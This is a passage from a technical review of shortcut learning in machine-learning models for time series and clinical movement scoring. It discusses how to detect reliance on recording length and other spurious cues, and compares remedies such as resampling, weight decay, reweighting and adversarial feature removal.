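*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* proposes a detector for a narrower case, a shortcut at one fixed point in time. It needs only the trained network and its training data. For each class c and time step t, it averages the gradient of the loss over the recordings in the class and takes the absolute value:

δ(t, c) = |average of ∂loss/∂x(t) over class c|

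SAG(c) = largest δ(t, c) / sum of δ(t, c) over all time steps

The SAG ("shortcut aggregate gradient") score is 1 if a single time step has all the influence and 1/300 if 300 time steps have equal influence. The detector reports a shortcut when any class scores above 0.15.

The researchers tested the detector on two-class datasets from a public archive of time series. They added a small spike to the first time step of every training recording in one class, left the test data unchanged, and trained a ResNet18 network. On GunPoint, a dataset of human motion, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, about the level of guessing. They evaluated the detector on the 24 of 40 eligible datasets where the spike clearly harmed the network. It correctly flagged the altered class in 19 of them and wrongly flagged the other class four times. It flagged neither class in networks trained on the original data.

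The absence of false alarms depends on the choice of threshold. The highest score on unaltered data was 0.1457, just under the threshold of 0.15, and the paper does not describe choosing that threshold on separate datasets. The highest score came from a dataset with only 24 time steps. The threshold is much harder to reach in a recording of 900 steps, where each step would score about 0.001 if all had equal influence.

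We can learn little about length from this experiment because all the recordings within a dataset had the same number of time steps. Moreover, the detector looks for influence concentrated at one time step, and a network that counted rows would produce no such peak. If the network relied on the edge of the padding, the peak would fall at a different step in each recording, and averaging would spread it out. The detector could also flag a legitimate cue, such as the lowest point of the squat, if preprocessing aligned it at the same step in every repetition. It would be more useful for finding a click or jolt at the start of the recordings from one laboratory.

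### Attention weights as a dataset audit

Some networks contain weights that look like a ready-made explanation. Sadeghsalehi (2025), in *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, used recordings of people walking ten metres, turning and walking back with IMUs on the head, lower back and both feet. A separate branch of the network summarised each sensor's data. An attention layer then gave the four summaries positive weights that added up to 100%, and the network classified their weighted sum. These are the average weights on the test data:

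| Task | Head | Lower back | Left foot | Right foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease or healthy | 32.9% | 3.4% | 11.2% | 52.5% |
| Hip osteoarthritis or healthy | 6.3% | 22.7% | 0.1% | 71.0% |
| Stroke or healthy | 22.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.4% |
| Parkinson's disease or stroke | 51.5% | 0.2% | 46.8% | 1.5% |

The network's neglect of the left foot was surprising for osteoarthritis and stroke, where clinicians compare the two sides. Sadeghsalehi checked the dataset's description and found a right/left ratio of 15/0 for hip osteoarthritis and a right/left/ambidextrous ratio of 47/2/0 for stroke. Sadeghsalehi concluded that nearly all the one-sided cases affected the right side, and that the network had exposed this imbalance by learning to detect an abnormal right foot. Such a network could miss patients whose left side is affected.

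The weights support part of this explanation. The left foot's summary was multiplied by almost zero, so it can have contributed very little to the classification. But the weights don't show why the network relied so little on that foot. Both feet record much the same walk, so a network that needs only one may come to rely on either. Something like this may have happened in the Parkinson's task, where the right foot got nearly five times the weight of the left without any reported imbalance. The last task is even harder to reconcile with the explanation. If nearly all the strokes affected the right side, the right foot should help distinguish stroke from Parkinson's disease, yet its weight was 1.5%. Sadeghsalehi suggests that the network had learned to treat the right foot as confounded, but nothing in its training would have taught it that.

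The imbalance is also uncertain. "Ambidextrous" normally describes handedness, so the stroke figures may record which hand patients preferred rather than which side the stroke affected. They also add up to 49, although the group had 47 patients. The osteoarthritis ratio covers only 15 of 44 patients.

Each task had only one trained network, and the osteoarthritis test set contained two patients. The confidence intervals around the weights are narrow, but they come from resampling the test data and can't show whether a second training run would also put the weight on the left foot. Training several networks from different starting points would test that. Swapping the left and right sensor data at test time, with the axes mirrored, would show whether the network depends on the side.

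### Relevance maps for gait and exercise scoring

In *Explaining Machine Learning Models for Clinical Gait Analysis* (2021), Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues computed relevance maps for models that recognised gait disorders from the forces under the feet. They compared the maps with a statistical analysis of where the classes' force curves differed, and asked clinical experts to assess the maps. The maps were largely in line with known features of disordered gait. This agreement is reassuring about gross errors, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut, which would also produce a statistical difference between the classes. For example, if the patients walk more slowly, their force curves change shape, and both the map and the statistical analysis will highlight the affected parts.

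Spilz and Munz did not publish any feature attribution for FMS scoring. They suggest using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from the inputs, to find out which of the 17 IMUs they could leave out. That could help simplify the equipment, but it would not reveal reliance on length, because all the sensors have the same number of time steps and removing one leaves length available from the other 16. They also suspect that the network relies on inactivity at the start and end of a repetition. They could test this by totaling the attributions over those stretches, then trimming the stretches to see whether the score changes.

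### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Explanations are appealing because they might reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to images the network had put in other classes and measured the percentage that moved to the class that had carried the signal in training. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of the images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for each of the three signals.

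They then compared the heat maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the added signal, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. For the hospital tag in hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on networks that relied on the tag, but 0.46 to 0.61 on normal networks shown the same tagged images. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient method scored 0.71 when the network used the tag and 0.76 when it did not. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that a network relied on it. All the methods had trouble with the blurred background, which, like recording length, isn't an object that a map can highlight.

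Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had heard about possible shortcuts beforehand. These are the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
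| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People rejected the shortcut network only when they had been given a warning and had seen concept scores. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores made people somewhat more cautious about the network. Concept scores measure how sensitive a prediction is to a concept the analyst has defined in advance, such as the presence of a tag, so they do little to help someone who has not thought of the tag.

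Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each of three added signals, they trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that did not, all on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on networks it had not seen. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. This qualifies the earlier result, but the classifier had learned from labelled examples of the same shortcut. To apply the method to squat scoring, an analyst would have to train networks to rely on recording length, and so would already suspect that shortcut.

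More recent work has not settled the matter. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) finds that LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, tend to justify a model's output after the fact instead of showing how the inputs led to it, particularly when the data contain spurious correlations. Its proposed remedy, adding checks with altered inputs, reduced the problem by only 1.8% on average in synthetic data. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps where shortcuts lie in images, but starts from attributes the analyst already knows.

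The most encouraging result is for sound. Adebayo and colleagues had said it was unclear whether their findings would extend to time series. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) collected the stretches of audio that explanations marked as important and looked for sounds that recurred across a whole class. In datasets where they controlled which sounds occurred together, the method reliably uncovered learned shortcuts, such as a network that used laughter to detect applause. Gyroscope data would be harder, because few people could recognise a cue in it as they can recognise unexpected laughter in a clip. Playing back the matching video or a skeleton animation might help. The method would suit idle time or a jolt at the start of a recording better than total length, which can't be heard or seen in any one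 stretch.

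## What happens when length is removed or balanced

When a network relies on duration but the rubric doesn't score it, researchers can change the recordings, the training procedure or the network's inputs. Each remedy removes something different and has a drawback.

| Remedy | What it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling to a fixed length | The number of time steps | Overall speed, if the input consists of positions or orientations |
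| Discarding recordings outside the shared range | Lengths that occur with only one score | Data, especially very fast and very slow repetitions |
| Changing lengths artificially | Part of the link between length and score | Possible damage to the recording, or a new cue |
| Weight decay | Nothing in the data, but it discourages large weights | Some accuracy, with no guarantee that length is the cue that loses influence |
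| Hiding length from the network's internal features | Whatever in those features predicts length | Information about form that goes with length |
| Reweighting | The link between length and score in the training loss | Heavy dependence on a few unusual repetitions |
| Giving duration as a separate input | Nothing, but it makes the effect of duration visible | An uncertain division between form and duration |

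### Discarding or editing training examples

The clearest results come from text experiments in which Baillargeon and Lamontagne made a review's length predict whether it was positive. They tried two remedies that change only the training data.

The first method was to discard every review outside the range of lengths that the two classes shared. In the Yelp data with 50% overlap, for example, the positive reviews had up to 230 tokens and the negative ones at least 90, so this left only reviews of 90 to 230 tokens. The second method was to edit reviews to make the lengths more alike. For the short class, this meant inserting blanks, about 15 for every 100 tokens, which RoBERTa's pretrained language model filled in. For the long class, it meant replacing pairs of neighbouring words with a single blank for the model to fill.

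The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the complete test sets. The figures in brackets are the overlap after editing.

| Reviews | Overlap | No remedy | Discarding | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% (84%) |
| Amazon | 50% | 70.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% (65%) |
| Amazon | 25% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 69.2% (46%) |
| Amazon | 0% | 53.2% | Impossible | 62.8% (24%) |
| Yelp | 80% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% (89%) |
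| Yelp | 50% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% (62%) |
| Yelp | 25% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% (40%) |
| Yelp | 0% | 56.0% | Impossible | 69.0% (15%) |

Wherever there was any overlap, discarding brought accuracy back to about the level of a model trained on the unaltered reviews (94.7% for Amazon and 97.6% for Yelp). In one case, all the remaining Amazon reviews had between 70 and 85 tokens, yet the model still did well on a test set with reviews of every length. With no overlap, discarding would leave nothing to train on.

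Results this good are unlikely with movement datasets. The Amazon collection has 3.6 million reviews, and RoBERTa had already learned a great deal about language, so training could still work without most of the data. The reviews also had similar lengths in both classes before the researchers created the imbalance, so restricting the data to the shared range of lengths restored the balance. In natural data, length can still predict the score within that range. Suppose 100 good and 100 poor squats all last between two and four seconds, but 80 of the good ones take less than three seconds and 80 of the poor ones take more. A three-second threshold would classify 80% of them correctly. Balancing the number of good and poor squats on each side of the threshold would require discarding 120 of the 200.

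Editing improved accuracy in six of the eight cases. On the Amazon data, the gains were about as large as expected from the increase in overlap. For instance, editing raised the overlap in one case from 25% to 46%, and the resulting accuracy was 69.2%, close to the 70.3% from unedited data with 50% overlap.

The Yelp results were erratic. Length is unlikely to explain the drop from 94.4% to 86.6%, because editing had raised the overlap to about its level in the original Yelp data. Chance may have contributed, since each figure comes from a single training run, and the inserted words may have obscured the opinions in the reviews. Traces of the editing could also have become a new shortcut, because only positive reviews were lengthened and only negative ones were shortened.

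The same could happen if a researcher stretched only the good squats, because interpolation leaves traces too. It would be safer to alter squats of every score and draw all their new durations from the same distribution. Their sensor values would need to be rescaled as in a stretching test, and some squats would need a new score if the scale is timed.

### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training and leaves the data unchanged. Baillargeon and colleagues tried it on LSTMs trained to classify random sequences whose lengths did not overlap between the classes. A weight decay of 0.1 reduced accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is the right result for sequences with no content to learn. Dropout, which randomly sets some inputs to zero, made no difference at a rate of 25% and little at higher rates. This makes sense because dropout leaves the number of time steps unchanged.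 LSTMs with very few parameters also learned to use length.

The researchers then added an easy content cue, a time step filled with ones, and accuracy with weight decay stayed at 100%. They concluded that the LSTM now used the content. However, they write that they added the cue to 10% of the positive sequences. If so, a model that ignored length could be right at most 55% of the time, and the perfect score would show that the LSTM still used length. They may instead have meant 10% of the steps within each sequence.

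On the Amazon reviews with no overlap, weight decay helped only partly:

| LSTM | Length agrees with label | Length reversed | Complete test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 100% | 7.0% | 53.2% |
| Weight decay of 0.045 | 89.6% | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| Trained on unaltered reviews | 95.1% | 94.1% | 94.7% |

The accuracy of the LSTM with weight decay still fell by 26 points when length was reversed, while that of the LSTM trained on unaltered reviews fell by one point. Baillargeon and Lamontagne later reported that weight decay did not eliminate the use of length in their insurance work.

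Weight decay does not generally target length. In the earlier example with two perfect cues, the length cue was three times as large as the movement cue. Weight decay would still leave length with three times the weight of movement, because a larger cue needs less weight to have the same effect. The right strength is also hard to choose. Tuning on ordinary validation data would lead the researcher to use no weight decay, because weight decay reduced accuracy on reviews with the training pattern from 100% to 89.6%. To choose the strength, the researcher needs some data in which length and label do not go together.

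### Resampling and the loss of speed

Spilz and Munz avoided resampling in 2022 because it discards the time scale, and some evidence supports this objection. Sawada and colleagues compared a network trained on random crops of time series with one that accepted variable lengths. The network trained on crops was less accurate on some datasets of short series, and on almost all datasets of up to 217 time steps when the test series were cut in half. Sawada and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent interpolation, which destroyed information about the time scale. The problem is milder for whole squats, because they start and end at comparable points.

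In *AI-Based Stroke Rehabilitation Domiciliary Assessment System with ST-GCN Attention*, Lim, Kim and Choi (2025) recorded stroke patients and people without disabilities doing 15 upper-limb exercises, such as brushing their hair. They reduced every recording to 288 frames by dividing it into groups of neighbouring frames and keeping one frame from each group. They acknowledge that this loses some information, which could matter because one of the ten questions behind each score is whether the patient controlled force, speed and direction appropriately.

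Without frame dropping, the mean absolute error was almost the same (0.260 instead of 0.259), but the percentage error rose from 0.291 to 0.379. The same absolute error is a larger percentage of a low score, so the difference may come mainly from low-scoring recordings. Lim and colleagues do not explain how they handled unequal lengths without frame dropping, so the comparison doesn't show how much losing speed information reduces accuracy.

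Resampling recordings to the same length removes information about absolute speed, which matters more for some rubrics than others. The deep-squat criteria concern body position, and resampling preserves the positions, their order and their relative timing. But if finger positions from ten taps were resampled, uniformly slow taps would look the same as fast ones, and the network could not correctly apply the Parkinson's scale, which depends partly on speed. Resampled raw IMU data no longer show the recording's length, but the measured velocities still indicate pace.

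### Simulated squats with new scores

In 2025, the same group adopted resampling after all, but with orientations as the input. Spilz and colleagues resampled every repetition to 256 time steps using spherical linear interpolation, which rotates smoothly from one orientation to the next along the shortest path. Interpolating each quaternion's four numbers separately would generally produce values that are no longer valid rotations.

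The study covered three exercises. The deep squat and the hurdle step came from the FMS recordings, in which physiotherapists scored 15 people on each exercise. The third was an exercise for foot drop (difficulty lifting the front of the foot). Seven people performed about 210 repetitions of it, deliberately making two kinds of error, and the labels came from motion-capture measurements.

Resampling was only part of the preparation. The main purpose of the study was to create more training data, and each simulated repetition began with a real one:

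1. The researchers converted the orientation of each body segment into three angles that change over time.
2. They chose a target score and drew a new starting angle and range of motion from distributions for that score, exercise and segment. They had estimated these distributions from real repetitions, and experts had reviewed them.
3. They shifted and scaled the recorded angles to match.
4. Simulation software found the pose of a model skeleton that best fitted the new angles at each moment without breaking the limits of the joints.
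5. A set of rules based on the scoring criteria gave the result a label, and the researchers kept it only if the label matched the target.

The third step uses the formula

new angle(t) = (angle(t) − angle(0)) × (new range / recorded range) + new starting angle

In a squat where the thigh starts at 0° and rotates 60°, changing the start to 5° and the range to 90° puts the thigh at 95° at the lowest point. The timing of the movement stays the same throughout, so a shallow squat can become a deep one with a better score and exactly the same duration.

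This produced about 20,000 simulated repetitions per exercise. The researchers used 1,200 at a time for training, with equal numbers for each person and score. They first tested networks by five-fold cross-validation, with the same people in the training and test data. The figures are macro F1 scores.

| Exercise | Trained and tested on real data | Trained on simulated, tested on real | Trained on real, tested on simulated |
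|---|---|---|---|
| Deep squat | 0.923 | 0.814 | 0.455 |
| Hurdle step | 0.792 | 0.513 | 0.285 |
| Foot drop exercise | 0.952 | 0.933 | 0.634 |

Spilz and colleagues suggest that networks trained on real data did badly on simulated data because the simulated repetitions were more varied. The networks could also have done badly partly because they had learned to recognise people, since most people's real squats had predominantly one score. In the simulated data, identifying the person would give the right score only a third of the time. The foot drop exercise, in which everyone had performed all three classes about equally often, had the best result in the last column. But its labels were also the clearest, so this comparison does not show whether recognising people contributed.

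The resampled recordings also showed strong traces of identity when mapped with t-SNE, a method that places similar recordings close together in two dimensions. For the foot drop exercise and the hurdle step, the recordings clustered by person and did not separate by score, and the researchers say the squat data behaved much like the hurdle-step data. The map was made from the recordings, not from a trained network's internal features, so it shows that identity remained available after resampling but not that the network used it.

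### Results on unseen people

The researchers then left out one person at a time and trained with and without simulated repetitions. They report a macro F1 score for each person but no averages.

The simulated repetitions improved the squat results for nearly everyone, but the hurdle-step results were mixed. Most people's hurdle-step scores remained between 0.2 and 0.6, although three rose from below 0.2 to above it. On the foot drop exercise, two people with poor results reached perfect scores, and the others improved slightly or stayed high.

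All these networks, including those trained without simulated data, received 256 time steps per repetition. Removing differences in the number of time steps was therefore not enough to make the network reliable on new people. For squats, adding more varied postures helped much more, although the study did not include a padded version for comparison.

The researchers also tested whether a little data from the new person would help. They fine-tuned each network's later layers with two real repetitions by that person, both with the same score. Training on these alone could teach the network to give that person the same score every time, so they added either real examples from other people or simulated versions of the two repetitions with all three scores. With the simulated versions, F1 on the foot drop exercise exceeded 0.92 for every person.

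Even then, four people's squat results stayed between 0.48 and 0.61. The researchers mainly blame disagreement between physiotherapists, which removing or balancing length cannot correct. The physiotherapists disagreed on 20% to 70% of the repetitions by some of the people whose results stayed poor. Fine-tuning improved the network on one score and made it worse on another, as might be expected if nearly identical squats had different labels.

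### Why this is not a clean test of removing length

The 2025 scores are higher than the group's 2022 scores, but the treatment of length was only one of many changes:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep squat, known people (macro F1) | 0.900 | 0.923 |
| Hurdle step, known people (macro F1) | 0.645 | 0.792 |
| Sensors | 17 | 15 |
| Input | Acceleration and angular velocity | Orientations |
| Treatment of length | Padding and masking | Resampling to 256 steps |
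| Network | Three convolutional blocks and an LSTM | One convolutional layer, no LSTM |

The people and the handling of rare scores also differed. The hurdle-step result is especially uncertain because its standard deviation across the five folds was 0.127, nearly as large as the improvement of 0.147, and only eight repetitions in the whole dataset scored 1.

If removing length reduced accuracy, the other changes could have hidden the loss. A clean comparison would use the same orientations, people, splits and network design, and change only whether the repetitions were padded or resampled. The network would need to accept both kinds of input, because the 2025 design requires a fixed number of time steps.

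### Features that do not reveal length

Another approach lets the network receive length but trains it to discard the information. Baillargeon and Lamontagne suggested this as future work. In the adversarial version, one part of the network turns the recording into internal features, a second predicts the score from them, and a third tries to predict the length. The first part learns to minimise

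score error − λ × length error

so it benefits when the length predictor fails. The constant λ sets how much this matters relative to accuracy.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared this method with several that split the features into two parts, one for the task and one for the nuisance variable, and penalise statistical dependence between them. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays after training on data in which patients' sex predicted the diagnosis. These methods improved accuracy when the misleading correlation was strong. The best models were also trained with oversampling of rare combinations of diagnosis and nuisance variable, and they did better than models trained with oversampling alone, with a similar amount of computation.

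Oversampling may be important because hiding a variable can also hide part of the right answer. If true scores have a correlation of 0.8 with length, predictions uncorrelated with length can reach a correlation of at most √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with the true scores. A network that judged form perfectly would fail a requirement that its scores be uncorrelated with length, because they would correlate with length just as the true scores do. A better requirement would be that length be unpredictable among repetitions with the same score. In balanced data, the two requirements are much more similar.

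*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection. It assumes that an outcome is the sum of an effect of the input and a direct effect of the nuisance variable, and proves that removing the correlation between predictions and that variable does not generally recover the effect of the input. Suppose raters deduct 0.3 points for each extra second, and slower people lose another 0.5 points per second on average because their form is worse. A network's scores then fall by 0.8 points per second. Removing the correlation removes all 0.8, although only 0.3 comes from the raters' response to duration. Slow patients with poor form would then get scores that are too high.

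### Reweighting fast and slow repetitions

Reweighting gives more weight to recordings that break the usual pattern between length and score. If 170 squats follow the pattern and 30 break it, weighting each exception 5.7 times as heavily gives the two groups equal total weight. This reduces precision: an average estimated from the weighted set is only about as precise as one from 102 equally weighted squats. A network can also memorise the 30 exceptions and keep using length for the rest.

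A related method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), minimises the loss on whichever group has the worst results. Here the groups might be defined by speed and score, such as slow squats with high scores and slow squats with low scores. In many applications it is hard to find out which group each example belongs to, but the length of a recording is always known.

The shortage of exceptions to the misleading correlation is a more serious problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods on images, using little data and a strong misleading correlation. The correlation was also present in the validation set, which had so few exceptions that choosing settings became unreliable. Splitting the eight hurdle steps with a score of 1 into fast and slow would cause the same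 problem.

The most consistent method in their comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training data to break the misleading correlation. The simulated squats work similarly, since they change the form and the score but keep the duration.

The choice of groups also matters. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested different groupings with Group DRO and resampling of the training examples. Some groupings raised accuracy for the worst group, while others lowered it compared with ordinary training. Splitting squats into short and long groups at three seconds could therefore help even if splitting them at four does not. Reweighting can reduce overall performance. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard group-robust training lowered the average loss across groups but reduced two F1 scores by 2.11 and 1.35 points. The paper's more stable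 reweighting method raised both scores by 1.13 points.

Continuous scores make grouping harder still. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shortcut to Nowhere* that such scores have no natural groups and that some combinations of score and nuisance variable may not occur at all. They divide the scores into narrow bins and give more weight to examples from sparsely filled regions. They also count examples with nearby scores and examples from similar groups when measuring how sparse a region is. A slow squat with a score of 80 out of 100 would thus get less extra weight if several slow squats had scores of 78 and 82. Their methods consistently improved results on images, code and other data. But if no slow squat has a score above 50, there are no high-scoring slow squats to reweight, and researchers would have to collect or simulate them.

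None of these studies tested reweighting on movement recordings. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* notes that most existing shortcut research relies on external attributes, such as gender or patient group. Length is a property of the recording itself, so methods that work for those attributes may not work for length.

### Duration as a separate input

Instead of removing duration, researchers can give it to the network in a form that people can inspect. Simply adding duration to the other inputs would make the shortcut even easier to use. Pfeuffer and colleagues instead keep its contribution separate, so that for a squat the model would be

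score = constant + effect of movement + effect of duration

A clinician could then see how many points a patient lost for being slow. If the rubric has no time criterion, the researcher could average the duration effect over the whole dataset, so two squats with the same movement effect would get the same score however long they took.

The network may still include duration in the movement effect. If it adds 0.1 points per second and the duration effect subtracts the same amount, the total score doesn't change, so different divisions between the two effects fit the training data equally well. Pfeuffer and colleagues reduce this problem by training the network first and then refitting only its last layer together with the separate effect. They use different data for the two stages and a penalty that limits the size of the weights.

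In simulated images, this method recovered the true effects with less data than training everything together. In brain scans with an artificially added misleading correlation, it performed nearly as well as a model trained without that correlation.

The effect of length is harder to separate because a network can calculate length exactly from a padded recording. Even unlimited data would not determine how to divide that effect between the movement part and the length term, so the split would depend on the penalty and the network's design. Resampled orientations would be a better input for the movement part because they contain much less information about duration. The model could then use the original duration only in the length term, which would also answer the objection that resampling discards speed.

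A simple sum does not suit every scale. On the Action Research Arm Test, exceeding the five-second limit lowers the score of a normal movement by one point, but a movement completed with great difficulty scores 2 whether or not it exceeds the limit, so no fixed deduction for time can reproduce both cases. A system could instead use a network to judge the movement and a separate rule to apply the limit.
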